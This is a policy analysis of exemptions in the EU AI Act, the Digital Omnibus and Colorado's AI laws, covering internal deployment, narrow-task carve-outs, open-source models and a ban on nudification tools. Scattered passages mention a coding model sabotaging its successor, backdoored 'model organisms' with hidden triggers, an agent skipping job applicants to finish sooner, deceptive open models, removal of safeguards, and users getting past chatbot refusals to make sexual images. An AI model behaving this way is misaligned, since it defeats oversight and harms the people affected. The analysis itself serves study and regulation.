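Pistillo calls the question open but favours reading the Act as covering any system used internally in the EU, along with the model that is part of it. This reading would exclude only work before the first internal use and systems built purely for science. His argument is strong for systems, because "own use" appears in an article, but weaker for models, where it depends on the recital.

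The weaker half matters more because the duties to look for dangerous capabilities and reduce systemic risk apply to the model. A coding assistant falls outside the Act's high-risk categories, so if the Act covers it only as a system, the company has to do little beyond supporting its staff's AI literacy.

### A model that writes its successor's code

Suppose a California company has trained a general-purpose model with systemic risk and plans to sell it next year. For now, its engineers in California and Paris use the model to write training code for its successor.

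| Clause | When it applies | The coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6), science | The company built the model and uses it only for scientific research | Does not fit: the company means to sell it, and its work improves a product |
| Article 2(8), development and testing | Nobody has put the model into service yet | Fits until engineers start using it for real work |
| Article 3(11), own use | The company supplies a system for its own use in the EU | Fits the Paris office, but not the one in California |
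| Recital 97, integration | The model is part of a system that the company has put into service | Fits, because engineers use it through a coding tool |
| Recital 97, internal processes | The work is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights | Arguable |

The company might correctly say that it is still testing the model, since every task shows how well the model works, but the engineers are also using it for its intended purpose, and the company keeps the code it writes. Kwon and Casper observe that the company describes such a system as "R&D" although what it does is "operational". They also warn that a model may move from experiment to daily use so gradually that no single day counts as its deployment. Here, a sensible date would be the day the Paris engineers first put code written by the model into the real training program.

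The exclusion for internal processes is harder to judge. Writing code does not directly affect anyone's rights, so whether the exclusion applies depends on whether the work is essential to a product. The company can argue that the product it sells today does not need this code, and that its engineers could write the code themselves. A regulator can reply that the successor is a product too. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's code, and work on that scale would be hard to call inessential. The regulator's reading seems better, though no court has tested it.

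On balance, the company has put the model into service in Paris and owes the duties for models. If only the California office used the model, it could do the same damage by sabotaging its successor's code, but the company would probably owe nothing for it until releasing it in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies when someone uses their system's output in the EU, so sending the code to Paris might bring the system under the Act, but that clause mentions only systems, not models.

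### What regulators can see

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how American and European rules deal with internal deployment: unclear scope, assessments made at a single point in time, and regulators' lack of information. On scope, they too think the Act probably covers most internal use, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support.

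The second gap arises because internal systems keep changing. A company that sells a model has reasons to keep each version stable for its customers. Inside the company, though, engineers can change the model from week to week by retraining it on their own code, connecting it to other AI systems or splitting it into several versions. The system may therefore be very different two months after it was assessed.

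Regulators lack information because internal use leaves little evidence outside the company. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. An internal model gets none of this attention, so regulators may not know it exists. They can demand documents, but only if they know what to ask for and whom to ask.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI partly addresses this. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show how they meet the duties for models. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks over a model's whole life, including during development, and may continue to develop or use the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It also calls for new evaluations after certain changes, such as more computation or access to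 new tools, which partly closes the second gap.

The Code still lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether a change is large enough to undermine their earlier safety case. A company could make twenty small changes and consider each one minor, even if together they made the model far more capable.

The Code's main limit is in what companies have to send to regulators. Every signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of how it manages risk. The detailed Model Report, which covers evaluation results and what the model can do, is due only when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators may see a company's policies and its eventual accidents, but not what its internal models can do in the meantime. California and New York at least require large developers to submit regular summaries of the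 risks from internal use.

This conclusion is in tension with Kwon and Casper's own reading of Recital 97. If internal use usually counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due at that point too, and the third gap would be much smaller. If it does not count, the gap is as wide as they describe, and a company that never releases a model may not even owe the lifecycle duties for it. How much regulators get to see therefore depends largely on whether internal use counts.

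Even on the narrow reading, regulators get some information, but only after the older model has been used to develop its successor. When the successor reaches the market, its Model Report has to include a high-level description of how the company plans to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. If the company also releases the older model, that model's report has to describe its use in developing other models.

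Regulators have also gained powers since Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026. According to EUbusiness, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model. The office can order the company to provide access to a system and to keep documents, and it can inspect the company's premises in the EU. These powers are considerable, but they do not show the AI Office which internal systems exist, and many of the most capable ones run in the United States.

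### The case for the exclusions

If the law required every model to be safe enough to sell, it would forbid some of the experiments that show how to remove dangerous tendencies. Safety researchers deliberately train models to misbehave, called "model organisms", so that they can study the misbehaviour under controlled conditions. Pistillo cites one experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and checked whether safety training removed it, and another in which they gave a model a secret objective so that auditors could practise finding it.

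Another, broader argument for the exclusions is freedom of science. Researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will show, so requiring a risk assessment first would favour safe and predictable work. Large companies could also afford the paperwork more easily than universities. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight of internal deployment, accept that badly designed rules could discourage useful experiments and that companies have legitimate secrets to protect.

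These are good reasons to exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave and keep on their own computers, and Article 2(6) probably does exempt it. They are much weaker reasons to exempt a commercial model that writes its company's code every day. Article 2(6) also leaves some safety research unprotected, because it covers only AI built specifically for science. Researchers who study a company's main model have to rely on Article 2(8), which stops applying once the company puts that model into service.

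Kwon and Casper suggest separating the two cases by basing duties on what a system does rather than on what its developer calls it. The duties would apply if the company relied on the system's work, if the system had access to sensitive infrastructure, or if it ran with reduced safeguards. The first two conditions would cover the coding model but not most model organisms. The third would also cover model organisms, since their makers have left out the safeguards on purpose.

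## The EU exemptions for narrow tasks and for AI inside regulated products

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. Companies that sell these systems have to manage risks, check training data, keep logs and make sure a human can step in. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that making a system comply with the Act can cost up to €400,000, so companies have good reason to try to avoid the high-risk classification.

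A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if EU product law requires an outside body to check the product. Article 6(2) covers AI intended for a use listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control.

Annex III systems and AI inside regulated products have separate exemptions. Under Article 6(3), a company can exempt its Annex III system by showing that it plays too small a part in a decision to matter. For products, the Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery to a separate law.

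### Four ways out of Annex III

Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A system qualifies if it meets any of four conditions. The examples come from Recital 53 of the Act and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Condition | What qualifies | What goes too far |
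|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Spotting anomalies in how a teacher grades | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
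| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The European Commission reads all four narrowly in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Its reading could still change, because the guidelines are a draft. The part on general principles also states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

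A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting who will do well in a job is profiling, though sorting people by age or height may not be.

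The override also protects people other than the applicant. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a firm's past hiring patterns. The tool could meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters. This casts doubt on the teacher example in Recital 53, since it is hard to report that a teacher's grading has become erratic without evaluating the teacher's work.

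### Whether a human decision breaks the chain

The four conditions make sense if AI harms people through decisions about them, and if it does not cause the harm when a human decides afterwards. The main rival explanation is cost. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have classified every system with an Annex III purpose as high-risk, and lawmakers may have added the exemption to regulate fewer systems.

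The profiling override is better evidence of what lawmakers believed about harm. Lawmakers who cared only about cost would have had little reason to add it, because many of the tools companies most want to sell, such as those that score job applicants, profile people. But data protection law already singled out profiling, so the drafters may have added the override partly out of habit.

The Commission does not let a company escape the high-risk category just by having a person approve the system's output. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, is preparatory or improves finished work. On this view, a human decision breaks the causal link between the system and any harm only if the system has not already judged the case.

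Research on deference to machines supports the Commission's caution. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to alert them to an event, those volunteers were more likely to miss it than the ones working without a computer. They also followed some of the computer's wrong instructions, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

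Wilson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people chose between job candidates, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured that race too, in up to 90 per cent of cases, so being free to ignore the AI did little to protect the candidates.

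People do not always defer to algorithms, however. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often stopped using it, even when it made better forecasts than they did. Recruiters may get few chances to lose trust this way, because they seldom learn how a rejected candidate would have done.

These experiments are a good reason for the Act to keep covering tools that recommend or rank. They also raise doubts about some exempt tools. Software that flags contradictions in finished decisions recommends nothing, but a busy official may take the absence of a flag to mean that a decision is sound, much as the volunteers in the flight simulation relied on the computer to alert them. None of the three studies tested software that only files or checks documents, so they don't show how large this effect would be.

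Lawmakers knew that people can rely too much on AI systems. Article 14 requires that those who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of this tendency, or "automation bias". Exempt systems do not have to meet Article 14, so their users may never be warned about it.

### A tool that files, summarises and ranks CVs

Suppose a company sells recruitment software that converts CVs to text, files them by vacancy and sorts degrees into standard categories. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, but the Commission regards such work as preparatory if the software gives no candidate an advantage, in which case the company can claim the exemption.

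The next version summarises each CV. If it copies every candidate's employers, dates and degrees into the same fields, it resembles the Commission's example of software that displays an unaltered employment history, and probably remains exempt. A free-text summary is riskier because it has to leave things out. It might mention one candidate's prizes and another's two years out of work, shaping the recruiter's opinion before they have read either CV.

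The software loses the exemption once it is meant to write that someone is "a natural leader" or "a good fit", because evaluating a person from personal data is profiling. A change to the language model's instructions could be enough to remove the exemption. Even if the company asks only for facts, it cannot easily guarantee that every summary will contain nothing else.

The third version ranks the candidates and is clearly high-risk, even if recruiters can change the order. If the ranking uses the filing and summaries, the Commission treats the whole product as one high-risk system. The filing function can keep its exemption only if it is separable and does not materially influence the assessment of candidates.

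### Agents that chain narrow tasks

An AI agent could influence hiring without ranking anyone. Suppose it removes duplicate applications, asks applicants for missing documents and offers interviews to those with complete files until no places are left. The order in which it asks for documents may determine who gets an interview, even though each task looks narrow.

The Commission's answer is to assess the tasks together. If their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, the combination is high-risk even when each part would be exempt on its own. The guidelines explicitly apply this test to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The Commission says the test is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system.

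This works best when the company has planned the whole chain. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider has to assess before selling it or putting it into service, but an agent may choose its steps as it works. Suppose the provider intended the agent only to handle paperwork, and the agent starts skipping applicants it predicts will fail, because that finishes the job sooner. The agent now influences hiring, although its intended purpose has not changed.

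That risk is relevant to alignment, and a test based on the provider's intent is badly suited to it. An authority could later find that the company had misclassified the agent, but it might lack the evidence to do so because the Act's logging duty does not apply to exempt systems. Intended purpose, like the Act's market trigger, is a standard concept in EU product law, so its use here is weak evidence that lawmakers considered such agents and dismissed the danger.

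### Who checks the claim

A company decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market or into service, show them to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. An authority can reclassify the system and fine the company if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending the registration duty for these systems. Parliament and the Council refused but agreed to simplify the form, the law firm Cooley reports. Lawmakers explain in the EU's Digital Omnibus that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They removed the short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of member states where it is available. The public can still see which condition a company relies on, but no longer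 the company's explanation.

Keeping the register suggests that lawmakers had limited trust in companies' classification of their own systems. They would have had little reason to keep it if they trusted companies completely, and would probably have required advance approval of each claim if they deeply distrusted them. Parliament's 2023 proposal was closer to advance approval, since it required companies to notify an authority and gave the authority three months to object. Parliament may also have defended the register because it dislikes giving up what it won in earlier negotiations, so its refusal to drop the register is only moderate evidence of distrust.

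The register lists systems whose providers accept that they have an Annex III purpose but claim an exemption. A company that decides its product has no such purpose does not have to register it under this rule, so an authority may never learn of it.

### How firms may arrange themselves around the Act

Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They divide it into three tiers, depending on whether a company tries to escape the Act's scope, fit into one of its exemptions or move into a category with lighter duties.

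The company with the ranking tool could try to escape the Act's scope by adding what Yew and colleagues call a human "veneer" and arguing that a tool whose advice a recruiter can ignore has no real autonomy, and so is not an AI system. It could try to fit into an exemption by describing its work as research. It could also try to reach a more lightly regulated category by marketing the tool as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful for hiring, as Yew and colleagues suggest a company might do in education. Finally, it could define the tool's intended purpose so narrowly that a customer who uses it for hiring takes on the provider's duties.

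The argument about autonomy seems weak because the Act's definition of an AI system explicitly includes systems that produce recommendations. The argument about purpose is more promising for the company because the classification depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose.

Yew and colleagues offer these strategies as hypotheses and acknowledge having little evidence so far that companies are using them against the Act. They rely partly on precedents from other fields. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover. Evidence about Article 6(3) itself will take time, because the article does not apply until December 2027. For the Act's categories in general, Yew and colleagues suggest that independent assessors could check the risks, so that companies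 don't assess themselves.

### Safety components and machinery

For AI in products, the theory of harm is more physical, in which a part fails and someone gets hurt. The Omnibus makes this explicit by specifying that a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component if those purposes have nothing to do with safety.

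Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new test for safety components as narrower. But AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. For example, software that sends lifts to different floors to reduce waiting times is exempt if a fault only makes people wait longer, but not if a fault could move a lift while someone is stepping out. This condition fits a belief about harm well, because lawmakers who only wanted to help manufacturers could have left it out.

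The European Union has gone further for machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation to a different part of Annex I, so most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers seem to have believed that existing product law could deal with the risks of AI only once AI rules were added to it. Recital 37 of the Omnibus says that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, including bias and "unpredictable model behaviour", and complements product law without duplicating it. Lawmakers also ordered the Commission to add to the Machinery Regulation, which would have been unnecessary if they had thought it sufficient.

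For other products, such as toys and medical devices, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. It also confirms that AI that meets the EU's separate cybersecurity law counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Both rules fit a belief that overlapping duties raise costs without improving safety.

The choice to move only machinery probably owes more to bargaining than to a belief about which product laws were adequate. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in the same group, but the final text moved only one. If the quality of existing law had decided this, medical devices would have been a strong candidate, because many of them already need clinical evidence and an outside check. Machinery was a plausible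 candidate too, since its regulation dates from 2023 and already mentions safety components that learn. Still, KAN, a German body that works on workplace safety standards, describes the change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

### The new dates

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in products, to 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

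IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause. Cooley reports that member states also raised concerns about the pace. The missing standards were a real problem, so the lobbying does not prove that the official reason for the delay was a pretext.

The Commission had proposed that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two dates now in the law. Cuatrecasas notes that Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they also get the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

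Some systems can avoid the high-risk duties for longer. A company that lawfully sells a CV-ranking tool to private employers before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design after that date without meeting those duties, until it makes a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

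## The EU exemptions for open-source AI

The EU AI Act also lightens the duties of some developers who give their work away. Open-source developers publish software under licences that let anyone use it, change it and pass it on. AI developers can do something similar by publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a suitable computer can then download the model and run it without asking the developer. As of December 2026, the best of these open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by only months.

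The Act has one exemption for open-source AI systems and another for open-source general-purpose models.

| | Article 2(12): systems | Article 53(2): general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that fall away | The few that apply to ordinary AI systems, such as supporting staff's AI literacy | Technical documentation for regulators, and information for companies that build on the model |
| Duties that stay | Those for high-risk systems, banned practices and transparency | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
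| What ends the exemption | A high-risk use, a banned practice or a use with transparency duties | Systemic risk, a restrictive licence or charging for the model |

Article 2(12) exempts open-source developers from very little, because its exceptions restore nearly all the duties the Act places on AI systems. The Act classes an open-source tool for ranking job applicants as high-risk, just as it does a commercial one. Like Colorado's list, the clause may exist mainly to reassure. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus left the clause unchanged.

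The clause may have one larger effect. Read literally, it means that the developer of an open-source tool that qualifies for the narrow-task exemption does not have to document and register the claim to that exemption, because the tool is not high-risk. Lawmakers probably did not want this, since they chose to keep the register in 2026.

Article 53(2) gives open-source developers a more valuable exemption. Without it, they would have to keep a record of how they trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and show it to regulators on request. Under Article 54(6), an open-source developer outside the EU also need not appoint a representative inside it.

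### When charging money ends the exemption

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence counts as free and open-source only if it lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies to get separate permission once they have a certain number of users. Developers may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups.

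The developer also may not charge for access to the model or for using, changing or sharing it. The exemption ends if academics use the model for free but businesses pay, or if users must buy support to get access. It also ends if the developer offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data counts as charging too, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure.

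Developers can sell optional extras, such as support or a premium version with more features, as long as the model itself stays free. Sales between microenterprises, the smallest class of company in EU law, do not count as charging.

These guidelines cover only models, so developers of systems still have little guidance on what a free and open-source licence is. Constantino and van der Linden complain that the Act does not make this clear.

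### Publication in place of documentation

In Recital 102, lawmakers give two reasons for Article 53(2): open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and they are already transparent if their weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The second reason implies a theory of harm in which a model does damage because the people who supervise or build on it know too little about it. On that theory, publication can replace documentation because outsiders can examine the model.

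The choice of duties fits this theory. Published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, and the European Commission gives this as the reason for keeping the duties on both. Lawmakers who only wanted to please developers would have had little reason to keep them. But authors and publishers had their own reasons to want these duties, so bargaining could have produced the same result.

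Other details fit less well. A model's weights are often billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Outsiders can test the model, but they cannot reliably work out how the developer trained it or which tests it failed before release. The documentation would have included this information, but in its place the developer has to publish only the architecture and basic information on the model's capabilities, its limitations and how to build it into a system.

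The exemption from appointing a representative fits the theory worst, because publishing a model doesn't give regulators anyone in the EU to contact. The rule on charging doesn't follow from the theory either, since outsiders can examine a model just as well when businesses have to pay for it. Lawmakers may have wanted to reward developers who share their work, and to stop companies from using the open-source label to avoid paperwork on a commercial product.

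### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

A model with systemic risk loses the whole exemption. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Its developer then owes the ordinary duties for models and some extra ones. The extra ones include notifying the European Commission and taking steps to make the model safe and secure, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Linux Foundation Europe, an open-source industry body, tells programmers in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

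This limit makes sense if some harms do not come from a lack of information. Suppose researchers discover that a published model is good at planning cyberattacks. Attackers can also read about the discovery and retrain their own copies to remove any safeguards. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add a filter for everyone at once, or switch the model off. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model from the market, but that does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

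Lawmakers therefore seem to have thought that openness could make up for missing information about a model, but could not prevent large-scale harm from its abilities. They also kept the documentation duties for open-source models with systemic risk, even though a large model's weights can be just as public as a small one's. This suggests that they accepted publication as a substitute for documentation only when they thought the potential harm was smaller.

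Openness may help more with alignment-relevant risk. If a model deceives its users, independent researchers can look for signs of this in its internal workings, which they usually cannot do with a closed model. But the Act does not require the developer of an open model below the systemic-risk threshold to look for deception. If researchers find it after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

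Responsibility for a modified model is also unclear. The European Commission treats a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently qualify, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less computation. Someone could therefore remove the safeguards from a very capable model without taking on any of a model provider's duties.

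### Pressure from developers

The main rival explanation for the exemptions is that European developers wanted lighter rules and governments wanted European competitors to the large American companies. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models that underlie AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, had argued for regulating products rather than models.

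Pressure of this kind would explain why lawmakers spared foreign developers the cost of a representative and made an exception for microenterprises. It could even explain why the exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. Few if any European models had reached 10<sup>25</sup> operations when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, so European developers would have given up little by accepting this limit.

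The rule on charging is harder to explain this way, because it denies the exemption to companies that give a model to researchers and sell it to businesses. But a company can still use the exemption to give away a basic version while selling a better one, which is also a common business model. On balance, economic motives probably best explain why the exemption exists, while the transparency theory better explains which duties it removes.

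### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing open models, also hosts "Spaces", web pages where people can use a model without installing it. For *Unmoderated by Design*, published on 28 July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for the same picture with her topless, using no tricks to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine models produced the image.

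Only 3 per cent of the Spaces the researchers audited showed any sign of checking the images produced. The researchers also set up their own Spaces and monitored the requests, 73 per cent of which were sexual. Most of these were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and nearly 7 per cent of the sexual requests involved a minor. The request figures cover only Hugging Face users who use image-editing tools.

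Closed models can also be used to make sexual images of real people. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, writes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, but Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that people can get around these refusals. The case that drew the most public attention involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users got it to produce countless sexual images of real people, including children.

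The findings about Hugging Face quickly reached regulators. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 30 July that the Commission was examining them. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's High Commissioner for Children had referred the matter to the Commission and two French authorities. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a member asked Hugging Face how it had reviewed such tools before they became public.

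The case supports one part of the transparency theory. Outsiders could test the models without the developers' help, and AI Forensics later built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make such images. But anyone looking for these tools could use them just as easily, and finding them did not by itself make them safe.

The case also does not show that Article 53(2) caused the harm. If the developers had been required to document how they trained and tested the models, regulators could have asked for that documentation, but it would not have blocked any images. A model far below the systemic-risk threshold can also do this kind of harm, because altering a photograph to make someone appear undressed does not require an especially capable model.

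*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in Parliament. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for only eight members. Many of the others appeared on pages that advertised undressing tools next to their names, or in search records that may never have led to an image. The study does not show how many of the images came from open-weight models.

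### A ban on the practice

The Omnibus dealt with this harm by banning a practice. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may supply or put into service in the EU an AI system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate steps to prevent them. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go to court.

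Lawmakers did not have to change the open-source exemption to add the bans, because Article 2(12) had never protected banned practices. They adopted the Omnibus on 8 July, nearly three weeks before AI Forensics published its findings. The digital rights group EDRi also complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. Lawmakers' decision to leave the exemption alone is therefore weak evidence that they had considered open models and thought them safe.

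In Recital 12 of the Omnibus, the European Union says that what a provider must do about reported misuse depends partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. The recital also lists possible safeguards. A company that runs a website can filter requests and watch for abuse, but neither measure protects a model that someone has downloaded. Removing sexual images from the training data and training the model to refuse are more useful for open models because their effects remain in the weights, though retraining may undo them.

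The ban also does not make developers responsible for images that their systems can produce only after "significant technical modification". Köver reports that the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had warned against holding open-source developers liable for every misuse, because this would hamper research and leave the market to a few large companies. She explains that under the new rules, someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. A developer might still be liable if it supplies a filter as a separate program that users can simply switch off, since doing so hardly seems a significant modification.

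It is also unclear whether the ban covers a developer who uploads only a model's weights. The ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats models separately, so the developer could argue that the weights are not yet a system. A Hugging Face Space is easier to classify as a system because people can use it directly, but the ban may apply to whoever built the Space rather than to Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models similarly treat the developer who uploads a model, rather than the platform that hosts it, as the provider.

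Platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission used that law to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. Its announcement did not mention Hugging Face. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the websites that direct people to undressing tools.

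The ban is probably weakest against someone who downloads a model for personal use. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban on use may not apply to a teenager who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph on a home computer. If the teenager first had to modify the model significantly, the original developer would not be responsible either. Criminal law might still apply, but only after the teenager had made the image.

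## Colorado's lists of exempt technologies, 2024 and 2026

Colorado has written exemptions for the same kind of AI law twice in two years, so we can see which exemptions survived when the law's purpose changed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) is the anti-discrimination statute with the anti-fraud exemption. Lawmakers postponed its duties until 30 June 2026, and the state has never enforced them. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the 2024 law from 1 January 2027.

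The 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and most deployers had to assess each system's impact every year. The 2026 law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. A company must tell people that it uses such technology and, if the decision goes against someone, explain the technology's role within thirty days. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable.

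| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Exempt if the system is meant for a narrow procedural task, or to detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement | Exempt if the task involves no inference about a person and no material influence on a decision |
| Everyday technologies | Eighteen items, unless they are a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Fourteen items, with no "unless" clause |
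| Fraud prevention | Exempt without facial recognition | Exempt, with no condition on facial recognition |
| Chatbots | On the list if a use policy forbids discriminatory or harmful content | Exempt if they are not intended for consequential decisions and a use policy forbids that use |
| Advertising, search and content moderation | No exemption | Exempt |
| Research and internal use | Exempts research and testing before release, except in real-world conditions | Lifts developers' duties for research systems and systems kept for internal purposes |
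| Deployers with under 50 staff | Free of the costliest duties, on conditions | No exemption |
| Banks | Deemed compliance if a regulator examines them under equivalent rules | No general exemption |
| Insurers | Deemed compliance | Deemed compliance, except when they act as employers |

### Which exemptions change anything

In 2026, lawmakers dropped the "unless" clause that had kept the 2024 list from exempting anyone. A calculator is now outside the law even if a lender relies on it to refuse a loan. The change matters more for "databases", which are also on the list. A company that screens tenants might argue that its product is only a database of past tenants, and the attorney general would have to argue that a product that scores people is more than a database.

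Spreadsheets are the one item with a new condition. They are exempt only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or language models, so a company cannot avoid the law by putting a language model inside a spreadsheet.

Several other exclusions in the 2026 law still don't change what it covers. Routine scheduling, for example, is exempt only if it does not materially influence someone's access to a job, home or service, in which case the law would not have applied anyway. The exclusions for advertising, search and content moderation have no such condition, so they matter more.

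If software shows a job advertisement mostly to men, a woman who never sees it has not been turned down and has no decision to appeal. Lawmakers who thought of harm as an unexplained decision could therefore exempt advertising and leave little of that harm unregulated, but lawmakers worried about discrimination would find the exemption harder to justify, because she may have lost a chance at the job due to her sex. Companies that sell advertising would also want the exemption, so it is only weak evidence of what lawmakers believed.

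The exclusion for internal purposes exempts a company only from a developer's duties. A company that builds a hiring tool for its own use does not count as a developer, so it need not write documentation for customers. But it is still a deployer, and owes its job applicants the same notices and explanations as any other employer.

### What the Senate added and dropped in 2024

The Judiciary Committee's rewrite of the 2024 bill was broader than the law that passed. It covered parole and sentencing decisions and access to water and electricity. It required developers of general-purpose models to mark AI-generated content and, unless the models were open-source, to document their training and testing. It exempted fourteen technologies and gave no special treatment to banks, insurers or small businesses.

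The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), which Senator Robert Rodriguez offered, removed all of those duties and added anti-fraud tools, video games, cybersecurity and chatbots to the list. It also added the relief for small deployers and the deemed compliance for banks and insurers. Such a large exchange of duties for exemptions looks like bargaining, though the amendment contains no explanation.

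The 2026 list contains the same fourteen technologies as the committee's version. Of the four that the Senate added, anti-fraud tools, cybersecurity and chatbots now have their own clauses, and video games are gone. Lawmakers probably did not remove video games because they had come to see them as dangerous, and the item had never had any effect.

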